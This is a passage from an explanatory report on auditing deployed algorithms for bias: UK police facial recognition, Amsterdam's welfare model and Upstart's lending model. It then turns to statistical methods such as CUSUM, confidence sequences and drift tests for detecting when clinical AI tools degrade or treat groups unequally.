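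| Asian men | 38.6% | 5.3% | 99.0% |
| Black women | 71.6% | 9.9% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 26.8% | 0.4% | 83.0% |
| White women | 14.9% | 0.1% | 92.1% |
| White men | 8.4% | 0.0% | 90.5% |
| All volunteers | 32.6% | 2.7% | 91.9% |

At 0.9 there were no false positives for any group, but the software missed 8% of true matches. The rates for small groups are uncertain. Only 60 Black women took part, and their rate of 9.9% has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points. Even so, the difference between Black and white volunteers at 0.8 is far too large to be plausibly due to chance.

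The people at risk from a false positive are those in the database, whom police may wrongly treat as suspects. Most of the wrong candidates belonged to the same group as the person in the search photograph, so who bears the risk also depends on whom police search for. With equal numbers of searches for each group and a threshold of 0.7, Black women made up 37% of the top-ranked wrong candidates. When the National Physical Laboratory adjusted the searches to match arrest figures, which include far more white men, the share of Black women fell to 9%. That was still higher than their share of arrests in those figures, about 1%.

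Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, revealed that police chiefs had learned of the bias in September 2024 from an earlier NPL review. The National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold enough to greatly reduce the bias, but reversed the decision a month later after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%.

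The fall of three quarters in leads looks surprising, because the system still found 92% of true matches in the NPL's photographs at a threshold of 0.9. Many of the lost leads may have been false. Alternatively, blurred security footage may produce low scores even for true matches, in which case the police would have missed real suspects at the higher threshold. The NPL used generally good photographs of volunteers, and warned that police might need to adjust the threshold for different image quality. The police could test these explanations by tracing a sample of leads and counting how many identified the right person.

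The Home Office and the chiefs' council refused to tell the journalists which threshold was in use. But the Home Office said that at the police's operational setting, the software found the true match in over 99% of searches where there was one. In the NPL's test, the software reached that rate only at thresholds of about 0.8 or lower, where error rates differed sharply between groups. It is therefore hard to accept the Home Office's description of the bias as arising in "a limited set of circumstances".

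Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the database was running a 2020 version of the software, which the manufacturer had since updated several times. The Home Office had already bought a replacement that it said could run at settings with no significant differences between groups, and planned to test it in operation in early 2026. Meanwhile, it relied on officers' checks and reissued their training and guidance.

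The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, learned of the problem only days before publication. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called this disappointing, given the office's regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

In November 2026, the police inspectorate reported that the checks were not always working. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises a Guardian article, quotes the inspectors' finding that some investigators did not know that a match was intelligence, not evidence. Others acted without enough corroboration. The inspectors also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. A week earlier, the government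 had announced new laws and an independent watchdog (Home Office, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, 2026).

It is still unclear how often the errors have harmed someone. By November 2025, police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, but Wilding and Boffey point out that nobody knows how many people the police have questioned after a false match.

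### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam tried to avoid such problems from the start. Its Smart Check model assessed welfare applications and selected some for city staff to investigate. In the Dutch government's algorithm register, the city said that the model used 15 data points, and that it had trained the model on historical data and tested it for bias on characteristics such as age, country of birth and nationality. The city would decide after a pilot whether the new method was better for residents.

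The first version of Amsterdam's welfare model was biased against migrants and men, according to The Digital Speaker's *Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*. The developers corrected this by reweighting the training data, so that some past cases counted more than others when the model learned. The city then tried the corrected model on real applications in 2023 and found it was biased against Dutch nationals and women.

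One possible reason is that the training data and the live applications came from different groups of people. The city could know the correct answer only for people it had investigated, and caseworkers had not chosen those people at random. Reweighting can balance the errors in such a set without balancing them among everyone who applies. Chance may also have contributed, since a pilot produces far fewer cases than years of records contain. Either way, the model's results on old data after reweighting were a poor guide to how it would treat new applicants.

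Amsterdam concluded that the pilot system was neither fair nor effective enough, according to the Pulitzer Center, which supported a journalistic investigation of the project. The city then scrapped the system. Stopping was easier than it would have been for the police, because the city had committed in advance to judging the results and could go back to having staff select the applications.

Amsterdam later responded to a public records request by giving journalists from MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw several versions of the model, along with data on how it had assessed real applicants. This let them check the city's account.

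### Upstart and less discriminatory models

Upstart is a US company whose model helps banks and investors decide whom to lend to and at what interest rate. Unusually, the model considers where applicants went to university. In February 2020, the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, argued that this could disadvantage people who had attended historically Black colleges. Upstart disputed the findings but began talks with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation. Under the agreement published by the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2020), Upstart appointed the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor to test its model.

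Before testing began, Upstart had already stopped grouping universities by students' average admission-test scores and started grouping them by graduates' incomes. It also added an adjustment so that universities attended mainly by one racial minority were not at a disadvantage on average.

Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) reported that the approval rate for Black applicants was less than 90% of the rate for non-Hispanic white applicants. The public report does not give the exact ratio. The monitor treated any ratio below 90% as large enough to matter, a stricter standard than the four-fifths rule. Women and Hispanic applicants also had lower approval rates than their comparison groups, but their ratios did not fall below 90%. Differences in interest rates were below the monitor's threshold.

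The monitor found no evidence that any single input acted as a proxy for race, but its method could not detect combinations of inputs that did so inside the model. A model can also produce unequal results without a proxy. Under US fair-lending law, a lender may have to replace a model that disadvantages a group if another model would meet the lender's legitimate business needs and disadvantage that group less.

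Relman Colfax therefore searched for alternative models by removing some inputs and adjusting the training settings. Two of the resulting models, shown below, illustrate the choice. The error measure is Upstart's own and covers both defaults and early repayment. Profit means the profit of the banks and investors that fund the loans.

| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Improved | Improved to at least 0.90 |
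| Increase in error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Change in accepted loans | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Change in expected profit | −3.6% | −12.2% |

Upstart would have earned more in fees under either model, because more people would have taken loans. The profit estimates probably overstate the cost to Upstart's partners, because they assume that the existing model's predictions are exact. The monitor's tests suggested that the existing model predicted too many defaults. Model 2 was practically as good as the existing model at predicting default alone.

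The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart updated its system before the analysis was finished. The monitor then asked Upstart to apply the same method to future versions, and they disagreed about how much accuracy a lender must be willing to give up.

An invented example shows how their tests differ. Suppose the current model's errors on five batches of borrowers are 480, 490, 500, 510 and 520 points, and an alternative's error is 5 points higher on every batch. Upstart compares the models batch by batch, so it would conclude from this consistent gap that the alternative really is less accurate and reject it. The monitor looks at how much the current model's results vary, which here gives an average of 500 with a standard error of about 7 points. The alternative's average of 505 is within that margin, so the monitor would accept it.

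Upstart's method is better at detecting whether a difference exists, because it tests both models on the same borrowers, so chance variation in the sample cancels out. But a real difference may be too small to matter to a business, and a model trained only for accuracy will usually be more accurate than one that also has to reduce disparities. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024) warns that if a fairer model strictly had to be equally accurate, lenders would "rarely if ever" adopt one.

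The monitor supported its view with another experiment, in which an alternative that was 8.9 points worse on loans from the training period was only 0.4 points worse on loans from the following quarter. The result is suggestive, but the researchers had used some later data to choose the alternative's inputs.

A weakness of the monitor's rule is that its margin measures statistical uncertainty, which shrinks as more tests are run, while the consequences of using a less accurate model stay the same. With Upstart's 15 or more batches, the margin would have been about 5 points instead of 10, and Model 2 would only just have passed. Some lenders instead set a fixed limit in advance, such as a 5% fall in a standard accuracy measure. That limit is arbitrary too, but the lender has to state openly how much accuracy it will give up for fairness.

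The monitorship ended in March 2024 without agreement on this point, although Upstart adopted nearly all the other recommendations. Upstart now tests for disparities before each model update and searches for alternatives when a ratio falls below 0.90. It told the monitor, Relman Colfax, that Upstart's stricter accuracy rule could still lead to substantial improvements. Relman Colfax did not verify this, so it is unknown whether the gap for Black applicants has narrowed.

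### How outsiders got access

All five investigations needed records of individual people or searches. Obermeyer's team needed each patient's score, race and diagnoses together, because the hospital's average costs would not have shown how ill Black and white patients with the same score were. Where records did not state people's demographic group, as in the tax data, researchers had to estimate it. The NPL avoided this problem by recruiting volunteers who stated their ethnicity, but its results describe those volunteers' photographs, not the searches that police actually run.

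Access came through a presidential order for the tax study, a records request in Amsterdam, and a negotiated agreement at Upstart. IRS policy still prevented Elzayn and colleagues from publishing details of how the agency selects returns, and the monitor's public reports left out the approval ratios to protect Upstart's commercial secrets. In the UK, the Home Office had commissioned the tests itself, and the public heard about the bias more than a year after police chiefs did.

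Outsiders who were given access could not force changes. The health software's manufacturer cooperated, but Upstart could decline the monitor's main recommendation, and police chiefs could restore a threshold they knew to be biased. These cases also do not show how common such faults are, because an organisation that refuses access is unlikely to appear among them. Relman Colfax suspected that many other companies would not have shared as much as Upstart did.

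## How does a monitor tell a real change from chance?

Even with the records it needs, a hospital still has to decide whether a bad month reflects a real change or chance. Suppose its sepsis alert normally catches 80% of cases, and last month it caught 36 out of 50, or 72%. An unchanged alert would do that badly or worse in about one month in nine, just because of which patients fell ill. If the hospital investigates every such month, it will waste a lot of staff time, but if it waits for a dramatic fall, it may overlook a fault for a year. Rao and colleagues report that one workshop participant thought people who monitor AI systems underappreciate this kind of uncertainty, and in fact ignore it.

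### From a baseline to an alarm

A monitor needs a measure, a baseline, a window and an alarm threshold. Here the measure is the share of confirmed sepsis cases that the alert caught, the baseline is 80%, and the window is one month. To set the threshold, the hospital has to know how much the measure varies when nothing is wrong.

*Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) recommends the control chart, which hospitals already use to check the quality of care. It plots the measure over time, with limits around its normal range. Some variation is predictable and unavoidable ("common-cause"), and some comes from an unexpected change in the system ("special-cause"). The limits should be wide enough to contain nearly all common-cause variation, so a point outside them probably has a special cause.

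For a proportion *p* measured on *n* cases, the standard deviation is

σ = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.8 × 0.2/50) ≈ 0.057

Monitors commonly set the limits three standard deviations from the baseline ("three sigma"). The lower limit is then 0.80 − 3 × 0.057 = 0.63, so the hospital investigates if the alert catches 31 or fewer of the month's 50 cases. If the alert is working normally, this happens by chance about once in 33 years.

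Now suppose the alert's true catch rate falls to 70%. It will catch 35 cases in an average month, which is well inside the limits. The chance that it catches 31 or fewer in any one month, and so sets off an alarm, is only 14%. The hospital will therefore wait about seven months on average (1/0.14) for an alarm, and the chance of a whole year without one is 16%. The alert will miss five more patients a month than it used to, or about 35 over an average wait.

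### Adding up small shortfalls

The monthly chart is slow because it treats each month separately. Four mediocre months in a row are stronger evidence than one, even if none of them crosses the limit. The cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence from successive months. According to *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring of clinical outcomes*, Page first described it in 1954, and manufacturers used such methods long before hospitals did.

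The hospital chooses a normal miss rate, θ₀ = 0.2, and a bad one that it wants to detect, θ₁ = 0.3. It then updates a score *S* after each confirmed case:

*S*ᵢ = max(0, *S*ᵢ₋₁ + *W*ᵢ)

*Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart for visualisation* gives a version for yes-or-no outcomes in which *W* is ln(θ₁/θ₀) = 0.405 for a miss and ln((1 − θ₁)/(1 − θ₀)) = −0.134 for a catch. Each value is the logarithm of the result's probability at the bad rate divided by its probability at the normal rate. Only the ratio between the two values matters, and it is about 3 to 1, so the hospital can add 3 points for a miss and subtract 1 for a catch. The score never drops below zero, so a long good period can't offset later misses and hide a fault.

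At the normal miss rate, an average month has 10 misses and 40 catches, which add 30 points and subtract 40, so the score stays near zero. At the bad rate, an average month has 15 misses and 35 catches, which raise the score by 10 points. The table shows four invented months after the fall, with an alarm threshold of 44. It leaves out resets to zero within a month, which could only raise the score.

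| Month | Cases caught | Three-sigma chart | CUSUM score at end of month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 of 50 | No alarm | 6 |
| 2 | 34 of 50 | No alarm | 20 |
| 3 | 35 of 50 | No alarm | 30 |
| 4 | 33 of 50 | No alarm | 48: alarm |

A fair comparison must set both methods to the same false-alarm rate, because lowering the threshold makes any method detect changes sooner. The next table compares them at two rates.

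| Method | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect the fall to 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly chart, three sigma | 33 years | 7.1 months |
| CUSUM, threshold 44 | 33 years | 3.7 months |
| Monthly chart, two sigma | 2.7 years | 2.3 months |
| CUSUM, threshold 27 | 2.8 years | 2.1 months |

CUSUM halves the delay in detecting a real change when false alarms have to be very rare. If the hospital can accept a false alarm every few years, a simple chart with narrower limits does almost as well and is easier to explain to the staff who have to act on it. A hospital with a single AI alert might well prefer the simple chart. At that rate per tool, a hospital with 100 AI tools would get a false alarm about every ten days, so it would have good reason to use CUSUM.

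Both methods assume that the hospital knows its baseline. If it estimated the 80% from 200 cases, the standard error is nearly 3 percentage points. If the true rate had been 77% all along, the CUSUM with a threshold of 44 would raise a false alarm about every three years instead of every 33.

### Looking often without crying wolf

Many people would instead run an ordinary significance test at regular intervals. At the usual 5% level, each test has a 5% chance of giving a false alarm when nothing has changed. If the hospital tests each week's cases separately, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, calls this a "fundamental trap", because a test repeated for long enough will eventually give a false alarm even if the model remains stable.

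Dividing the 5% among the 52 tests would solve the problem for one year. But it would make real changes harder to detect, and the hospital would have to decide in advance how many times to test.

Statisticians have developed methods, such as the confidence sequence, that stay valid however often the analyst checks the data. An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value if the analyst calculates it once, at a sample size fixed beforehand. A 95% confidence sequence is a series of intervals, updated as data arrive, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value.

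Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, turned this into an alarm. The analyst chooses a tolerance ε, the rise in the error rate that would be too small to matter. From the test data collected before release, the analyst calculates *U*, an upper bound on the original error rate. As correct answers arrive after release, the analyst keeps updating *L*ₜ, a lower bound on the current error rate, taken from a confidence sequence. The alarm goes off when

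*L*ₜ > *U* + ε

If the error rate has not risen by more than ε, the chance of ever getting a false alarm is at most δ, however long the system runs. The analyst chooses δ, for example 5%. The method works with any model, and the correct answers can arrive late or in batches.

This guarantee makes detection slower. Suppose the hospital measured its 20% miss rate on 1,000 cases. Hoeffding's bound, the simplest, gives a *U* of 24.3%. If the alert misses 30% of cases from its first day, even an ordinary lower bound, valid for a single look, would typically take about 250 cases, or five months, to rise above *U*. A bound that has to hold at every look would take more cases. Podkopaev and Ramdas recommend newer bounds that are tighter when errors vary little.

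A fault that starts late is even harder to detect. When conditions may keep changing, their test tracks the average error since launch, so low error in the early months partly hides a later rise. If the alert missed 20% of cases for two years and then 30%, its average would take another 18 months to reach 24.3%. One solution is to start a new test at every time point and raise an alarm when any of them does. The guarantee then applies to the average time between false alarms, as with CUSUM. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) also constructs a test for harmful changes, which is expected to detect larger rises in error sooner.

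*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) explains test martingales, another family of methods, as a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with £1 and bets that the data have changed. The monitor ranks each new case by how badly the model predicted it compared with earlier cases, then converts the rank to a number between 0 and 1, with low numbers for the worst predictions. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely, and no betting strategy makes money on average. A bet on bad predictions might multiply the gambler's money by 1.4 if the number is 0.1, and by 0.6 if it is 0.9. The chance that luck alone ever multiplies the initial stake by *c* is at most 1/*c*, so if nothing has changed, an alarm set at £20 has at most a 5% chance of ever going off.

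Ordinary versions of this method react to any change in the data. Prinster and colleagues reweight the earlier cases so that the monitor can adapt to mild changes in the patients. In one of their simulations, which they describe as a sepsis model, the patients become somewhat younger. The model predicts well for young adults, so no alarm is needed, and the method gives none. It gives an alarm when the patients become much older than those in the training data, or when the relation between age and risk changes, as it might if a new microbe affected children severely.

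*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) found that one betting-based monitor's median detection delay grew about ninefold when the change came after 4,000 normal cases, because its betting strategy had adapted to the long period without a change. Farran's own monitor, which tests whether predicted probabilities remain accurate, detected changes about as often as the best alternatives but took much longer when the change affected only part of the data.

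The guarantees also depend on assumptions about the data. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) replayed real streams of forecasts through a related type of detector, which raised an alarm in all 135 runs at every threshold tried. The paper recommends that anyone who claims a guaranteed false-alarm rate also publish how often the monitor raised an alarm on data known to be clean. A hospital can do this with little effort by first running a new monitor on last year's records.

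### Changed inputs

All these methods require data on which patients had sepsis. A hospital can check the inputs much sooner, because it has them as soon as the system runs.

Banks often use the population stability index (PSI). *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026), which deals with credit-risk models, lists stability indices among the usual tools. The analyst divides a variable into bands and compares the share of people in each band at the baseline, *b*, with the share now, *a*:

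PSI = Σ (*a* − *b*) × ln(*a*/*b*)

Suppose 30% of a hospital's patients used to be under 40, 40% were between 40 and 64, and 30% were older. Now the shares are 20%, 35% and 45%. The population stability index (PSI) is 0.041 + 0.007 + 0.061 = 0.11. Analysts conventionally treat values below 0.1 as stable and values above 0.25 as a large shift, so this shift would merit investigation. But these thresholds don't account for sample size. With ten bands and only 100 new patients, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 0.09.

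Two-sample tests take account of sample size and estimate how often two samples from the same population would differ at least as much as the two being compared. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test uses the largest gap between the two samples' cumulative distributions of a single variable. *An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support* combined this test with a classifier to compare sets of X-rays. The p-value was 0.41 without drift and below 0.001 when the images came from another manufacturer's equipment, and the model was also less accurate on those images. For images and other data with many variables, analysts often use maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the averages of many features calculated from each sample.

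Input data can change without making a model's results worse. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) reports an example using 239,235 chest X-rays from a three-site hospital system in Ontario, taken before and after COVID-19 arrived. The average AUC of a model for detecting 14 conditions barely changed during the first wave. A test that combined features of the images with the model's outputs did detect the change in the data, with some delay. In simulated shifts, a test on the outputs alone was nearly as sensitive as the combined test, and a test on the images alone was usually less sensitive.

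The flat AUC does not prove that the model was still safe, since a model can still recognise 14 familiar conditions but fail to identify a new one. Averaging also hid some changes, because scores for individual conditions changed more than the overall figure.

The test needed much more data to detect some changes than others. With 4,000 X-rays in each sample, it detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but it detected an increase in patients over 65 only at 30%, and in male patients only at 40%. With 500 X-rays in each sample, it never came close to detecting the increase in male patients. A small clinic might take months to collect 4,000 X-rays.

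In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether alarms correspond to harm. They altered public chest X-rays in 30 ways, such as blurring or brightening them, and ran them through two classifiers. One monitor compared the classifiers' internal representations of the images, and another compared their outputs. They also changed the internal representations without changing any output, so no diagnosis could be affected.

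| Test | Alarms from internal representations | Alarms from outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Altered images | 97% | 52% |
| Internal changes that left outputs the same | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Unaltered images | 3 of 60 | 3 of 60 |

The monitor of internal representations therefore correctly detected a change in the six harmless cases, but a hospital that withdrew the classifier in response would have done so unnecessarily. Watching only the outputs isn't enough either, because the internal monitor was a better guide to falls in AUC, although changes in the average output were the best guide to how far the predicted probabilities worsened. The alterations were artificial, and both classifiers fell short of the quality standard the researchers had set beforehand, although two better classifiers gave the same result for the harmless changes.

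After an input alarm, it is therefore better to collect correct answers sooner, or to check whether someone has installed a new scanner, than to switch the system off.

### When the correct answers come late or never

If the outcome takes a long time to appear, a hospital can monitor a substitute that appears sooner. Feng, Phillips and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts whether a patient will survive 30 days. The hospital could check how well the model predicts five-day survival and treat a decline in performance as an early warning. This works only if faults that affect the 30-day predictions also show up in the first five days.

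Other methods estimate accuracy without knowing the correct answers, typically from the model's own confidence. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% risk of sepsis. If its scores are calibrated, about 30 of the patients have sepsis, and the hospital can estimate how many cases a given cut-off catches or misses. But if a new infection raises these patients' true risk to 40% without changing their recorded symptoms, the scores and the estimated accuracy will stay the same. These methods therefore miss this type of drift, as input tests do.

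Training a second model to predict the first one's errors does not remove the difficulty. When Badea and colleagues tried it, their error models explained only 6% and 8% of the variation in error between images. They regard these models as a weak version of the technique and do not take the result as evidence against it.

A small number of correct answers helps a great deal. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a second model to guess the answers for all cases, then have people check a few and correct for the second model's mistakes. In its simplest form, the estimate is

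error rate = (error on all unchecked cases, using guessed answers) + (error on checked cases, using true answers) − (error on checked cases, using guessed answers)

Suppose the alert is wrong for 12% of 5,000 patients, judging by the guessed answers. Doctors review another 200 records and find that the alert was wrong for 15% of them, where the guessed answers gave 10%. The guesses understate the error rate by 5 points, so the estimate for all patients is 17%. If the guesses are good, this estimate is more precise than one based on the 200 records alone, because the 200 records are needed only to estimate the correction. The estimate is still right on average if the guesses are bad, and the analyst can then give the guesses less weight.

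Zhang and colleagues use these estimates in the confidence-sequence test of Podkopaev and Ramdas and keep its limit on false alarms. They need no assumption about the quality of the second model, but the checked cases must come from the same population as the unchecked ones. A hospital does not meet this condition if it reviews only the records of patients who complained or whom the alert flagged. It can meet the condition by choosing records at random, but it will then have to review many in which nothing went wrong.

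### When the alert changes the outcome

Even complete and prompt records can mislead if staff act on the system's predictions. Staff who respond to an alert may prevent the outcome it predicted, and the alert then looks like a false alarm in the record.

In the earlier hospital example, the alert catches 40 of 50 sepsis cases a month. If staff start treating flagged patients sooner and prevent sepsis in half of those 40, the records will show 30 cases, 20 flagged and 10 missed, and the catch rate will appear to have fallen from 80% to 67%. The alert is as accurate as before and patients are better off, but a control chart would eventually give an alarm. Feng, Phillips and colleagues write that the more effective an AI system is, the faster its performance "will appear to degrade".

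The bias can also hide a drop in the alert's accuracy. If staff stop trusting the alert and responding to it at the same time as it becomes less accurate, fewer flagged patients will avoid sepsis, so the recorded catch rate may stay steady.

Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, propose looking only at patients who did not receive the extra treatment, since it could not have altered their outcomes. These patients are mostly low-risk, so overall accuracy among them would be misleading. The method instead checks whether predicted risks match outcomes, for example whether about 10% of untreated patients with a predicted risk of 10% fell ill. A CUSUM then adds up any discrepancies.

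This is valid under either of two assumptions. The first is that doctors choose whom to treat using only the score and other recorded information, so that treated and untreated patients who look alike in the records would have done equally well without treatment. The second allows doctors to use unrecorded information, such as how ill a patient looks, but requires the resulting bias to stay constant over time. The second assumption could fail if doctors began to distrust the model and relied more on their own judgement. In the worst simulated case, this reduced the chance of detecting a fault by 30%.

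Trust in the model can also delay detection. If doctors treat nearly everyone with a high score, almost no untreated high-risk patients remain to be monitored. In the simulations, heavy reliance on the model made little difference when the fault affected low-risk and high-risk patients alike, but caused much longer delays when the fault mainly affected those at high risk.

The researchers also tried the method on 2,434 real surgical patients at the University of California, San Francisco, with a model that predicted nausea and vomiting after an operation. They trained the model on data up to May 2019 and began monitoring in mid-December. The CUSUM and a Bayesian method run for comparison both gave alarms in late 2020, and both charts had begun to rise in May. The hospital had changed its anti-nausea drugs, the pandemic had changed who was having surgery, and the virus had affected patients'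 general health, so the alarm could not identify the cause. The researchers had accepted a 20% chance of a false alarm, which is high, but a real change is likely because both methods gave alarms and there is a plausible explanation.

A version of the model retrained after every ten patients raised no alarm. But monitoring of that version began only in October 2020, after the apparent change, so this is weaker evidence for retraining than it seems.

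Randomisation avoids the need for assumptions about how doctors choose. A hospital could withhold the predictions from a random group of patients and compare the model's hidden scores with what happened to them. The lack of a warning might harm some of those patients. Feng, Phillips and colleagues consider randomisation the best approach statistically but say that its ethics need examination.

In *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) compare this kind of evidence with ordinary records, using the example of a model that predicts whether patients will be readmitted to hospital. Doctors can offer these patients a follow-up appointment. Without randomisation, the hospital can give more weight to patients whose treatment was unusual for someone like them, so that they stand in for similar patients who were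 treated differently. It must first spend time studying how doctors respond to the model. Every type of patient must also have some chance of each treatment, which is less likely the more accurate the model is.

A monitor can also check whether the predicted risks are too extreme for any group of patients. In simulations, this check was consistently the best at detecting faults among the methods that corrected for treatment, and it needed no preliminary study. But it doesn't produce a familiar figure such as the share of warnings that were right, and it may raise an alarm over a small flaw that the model had from the start.

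Ignoring the effect of treatment sometimes gave the fastest detection and sometimes among the slowest. Randomising treatment sped up detection when the fault concerned patients who received follow-up, because it put more people in that group, but slowed detection when the fault concerned patients without follow-up. A hospital that randomised treatment despite the ethical objections could therefore find the problem later than it would have from its ordinary records.

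## How can unequal treatment be tracked over time?

A hospital's overall miss rate can stay near 20% while the rate for a small ethnic group climbs, because the group has little effect on the average. The hospital could run the tests described above on each group separately, but it would have far fewer cases to work with, and it may not know which patients belong to which group.

### Too few cases

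Suppose that 5 of the hospital's 50 monthly sepsis cases come from an ethnic minority, and that the alert misses 30% of those cases and 20% of the rest. Statisticians usually plan a test to have 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a gap of the stated size, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no gap. The number of minority cases needed is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*k*] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

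Here 1.96 and 0.84 are the values from the normal distribution that correspond to the 5% and the 80%, *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two miss rates, and *k* is the number of majority cases for each minority case, in this example 9. So

*n* = 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.018) / 0.01 ≈ 180

At five cases a month, this takes three years. By then the alert will have missed about 18 more minority patients than it would have at the majority's miss rate. More majority cases would hardly help, because even if the hospital knew the majority's miss rate exactly, it would still need about 165 minority cases.

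Ten similar hospitals that pooled their records would have 50 minority cases a month and could collect enough to detect the gap in under four months. Pooling works well if the fault is in the model and affects every hospital equally. If only one of the ten has the problem, the pooled miss rate for minority patients is 21%, a gap of one point that the ten hospitals would need 24 years to detect. A longer window can dilute a gap in the same way. If the gap opened halfway through a three-year window, it would average only 5 points, and the hospital would need more than three times as many cases to detect it.

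A hospital that waits for 180 cases before testing will wait three years to detect even a much larger gap. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by adapting the betting method described earlier to compare two groups. In a simple version, the gambler starts with £1 and looks at one minority case and one majority case at a time. If the alert misses the minority patient and catches the other, the gambler's money grows by 25%. In the reverse case it shrinks by 25%, and if the alert treats both patients alike, it stays the same. As before, an alarm set at £20 has at most a 5% chance of ever going off if the two miss rates are equal.

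With miss rates of 30% and 20%, the gambler wins on 24% of pairs and loses on 14%, and needs roughly 230 pairs on average to reach £20. That takes nearly four years, so the simple version is slower than the fixed test for a gap of this size. If the alert misses half of all minority cases, the gambler needs only about 50 pairs, or ten months. The hospital also doesn't have to guess the size of the gap beforehand. Chugg and colleagues speed the test up by adjusting the stake to earlier results. They also offer a version that averages cases in batches, which makes use of the surplus majority cases.

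For a gap Δ and a false-alarm limit α, they prove that the expected number of pairs is at most a constant times

(1/Δ²) × ln(1/(Δ²α))

Halving the gap therefore more than quadruples this limit. A hospital may also decide to ignore gaps below some tolerance ε, in which case Δ − ε replaces Δ. If it tolerates 5 points, a true gap of 10 points is as hard to detect as a gap of 5 points would be with no tolerance.

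Chugg and colleagues compared their betting test with a common alternative, the permutation test, on credit, census and health-insurance data. A permutation test shuffles the group labels to see how often chance alone produces a gap as large as the real one. When it was rerun on each new batch of data without correction, it sometimes detected unfairness sooner than the betting test, but it also raised false alarms in more than half of the runs on fair models. With a correction for repeated testing, it was generally slower than the betting test. The betting test also works on records collected for another purpose, if the analyst knows how likely each kind of person was to be included and can reweight the records accordingly.

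### When nobody recorded the group

All these tests require data on each person's group. Many organisations don't ask for it, and US credit rules generally forbid lenders to ask applicants their race, with mortgages the main exception. American analysts therefore often estimate race using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines census figures on surnames and neighbourhoods.

Suppose that 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white, leaving other groups aside. The patient lives in a neighbourhood that is home to 6 in every 100,000 Black people in the country and 2 in every 100,000 white people. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the patient is Black is

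(0.4 × 6) / (0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 2) = 2.4/3.6 = 67%

This assumes that among people of the same race, surname has nothing to do with where they live. An analyst who counts everyone with a probability above 50% as Black will include this patient, and will misclassify one in three such patients.

Errors like these usually make a gap look smaller. Suppose the method labels 5 of the hospital's 50 monthly cases as minority patients, but one of the five is really from the majority, and one minority patient is among the other 45. If the true miss rates are 30% and 20%, the measured rates will be 28% and 20.2%. The measured gap is then 7.8 points instead of 10, and the hospital needs about 285 labelled cases instead of 180, which takes almost five years.

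The distortion can also go the other way, because the people the method misclassifies are not a random sample. Minority patients in mostly white neighbourhoods are easy to misclassify, and they may also be richer and get better care. If the alert misses 35% of the minority patients the method recognises but only 10% of those it misclassifies, the true miss rate for all minority patients is still 30%, but the measured gap is about 12 points.

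Asking people directly is more accurate, and it lets them describe themselves. But some will refuse, especially if they suspect that the answer could count against them, and those who refuse may be treated differently from those who answer. A third party can hold the answers so that the organisation under scrutiny never sees them, but people then have to trust the third party as well, and the data could also leak from there.

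Encrypted computation lets two organisations combine records without showing them to each other. Suppose a public registry knows patients' ethnicity and the hospital knows which patients the alert missed. The registry encrypts a 1 for each minority patient and a 0 for everyone else, using a type of encryption that allows addition. The hospital cannot read these values, but it adds up those for the patients the alert missed and returns the encrypted total. The registry decrypts it and learns that 14 of the missed patients were from the minority, but not which ones. The two organisations must still match their records correctly, and nobody can check the combined data for mistakes. A total of 1 or 2 may also identify a patient. Adding random noise to the totals protects people's privacy but makes the figures less accurate, especially for small groups.

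### What EU law allows

EU data protection law treats data on ethnicity, health and some other traits as "special categories" that organisations may not normally process. The EU AI Act made an exception for providers of high-risk systems who needed such data to detect and correct bias. IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI* reports that amendments widened this exception when they took effect on 27 July 2026.

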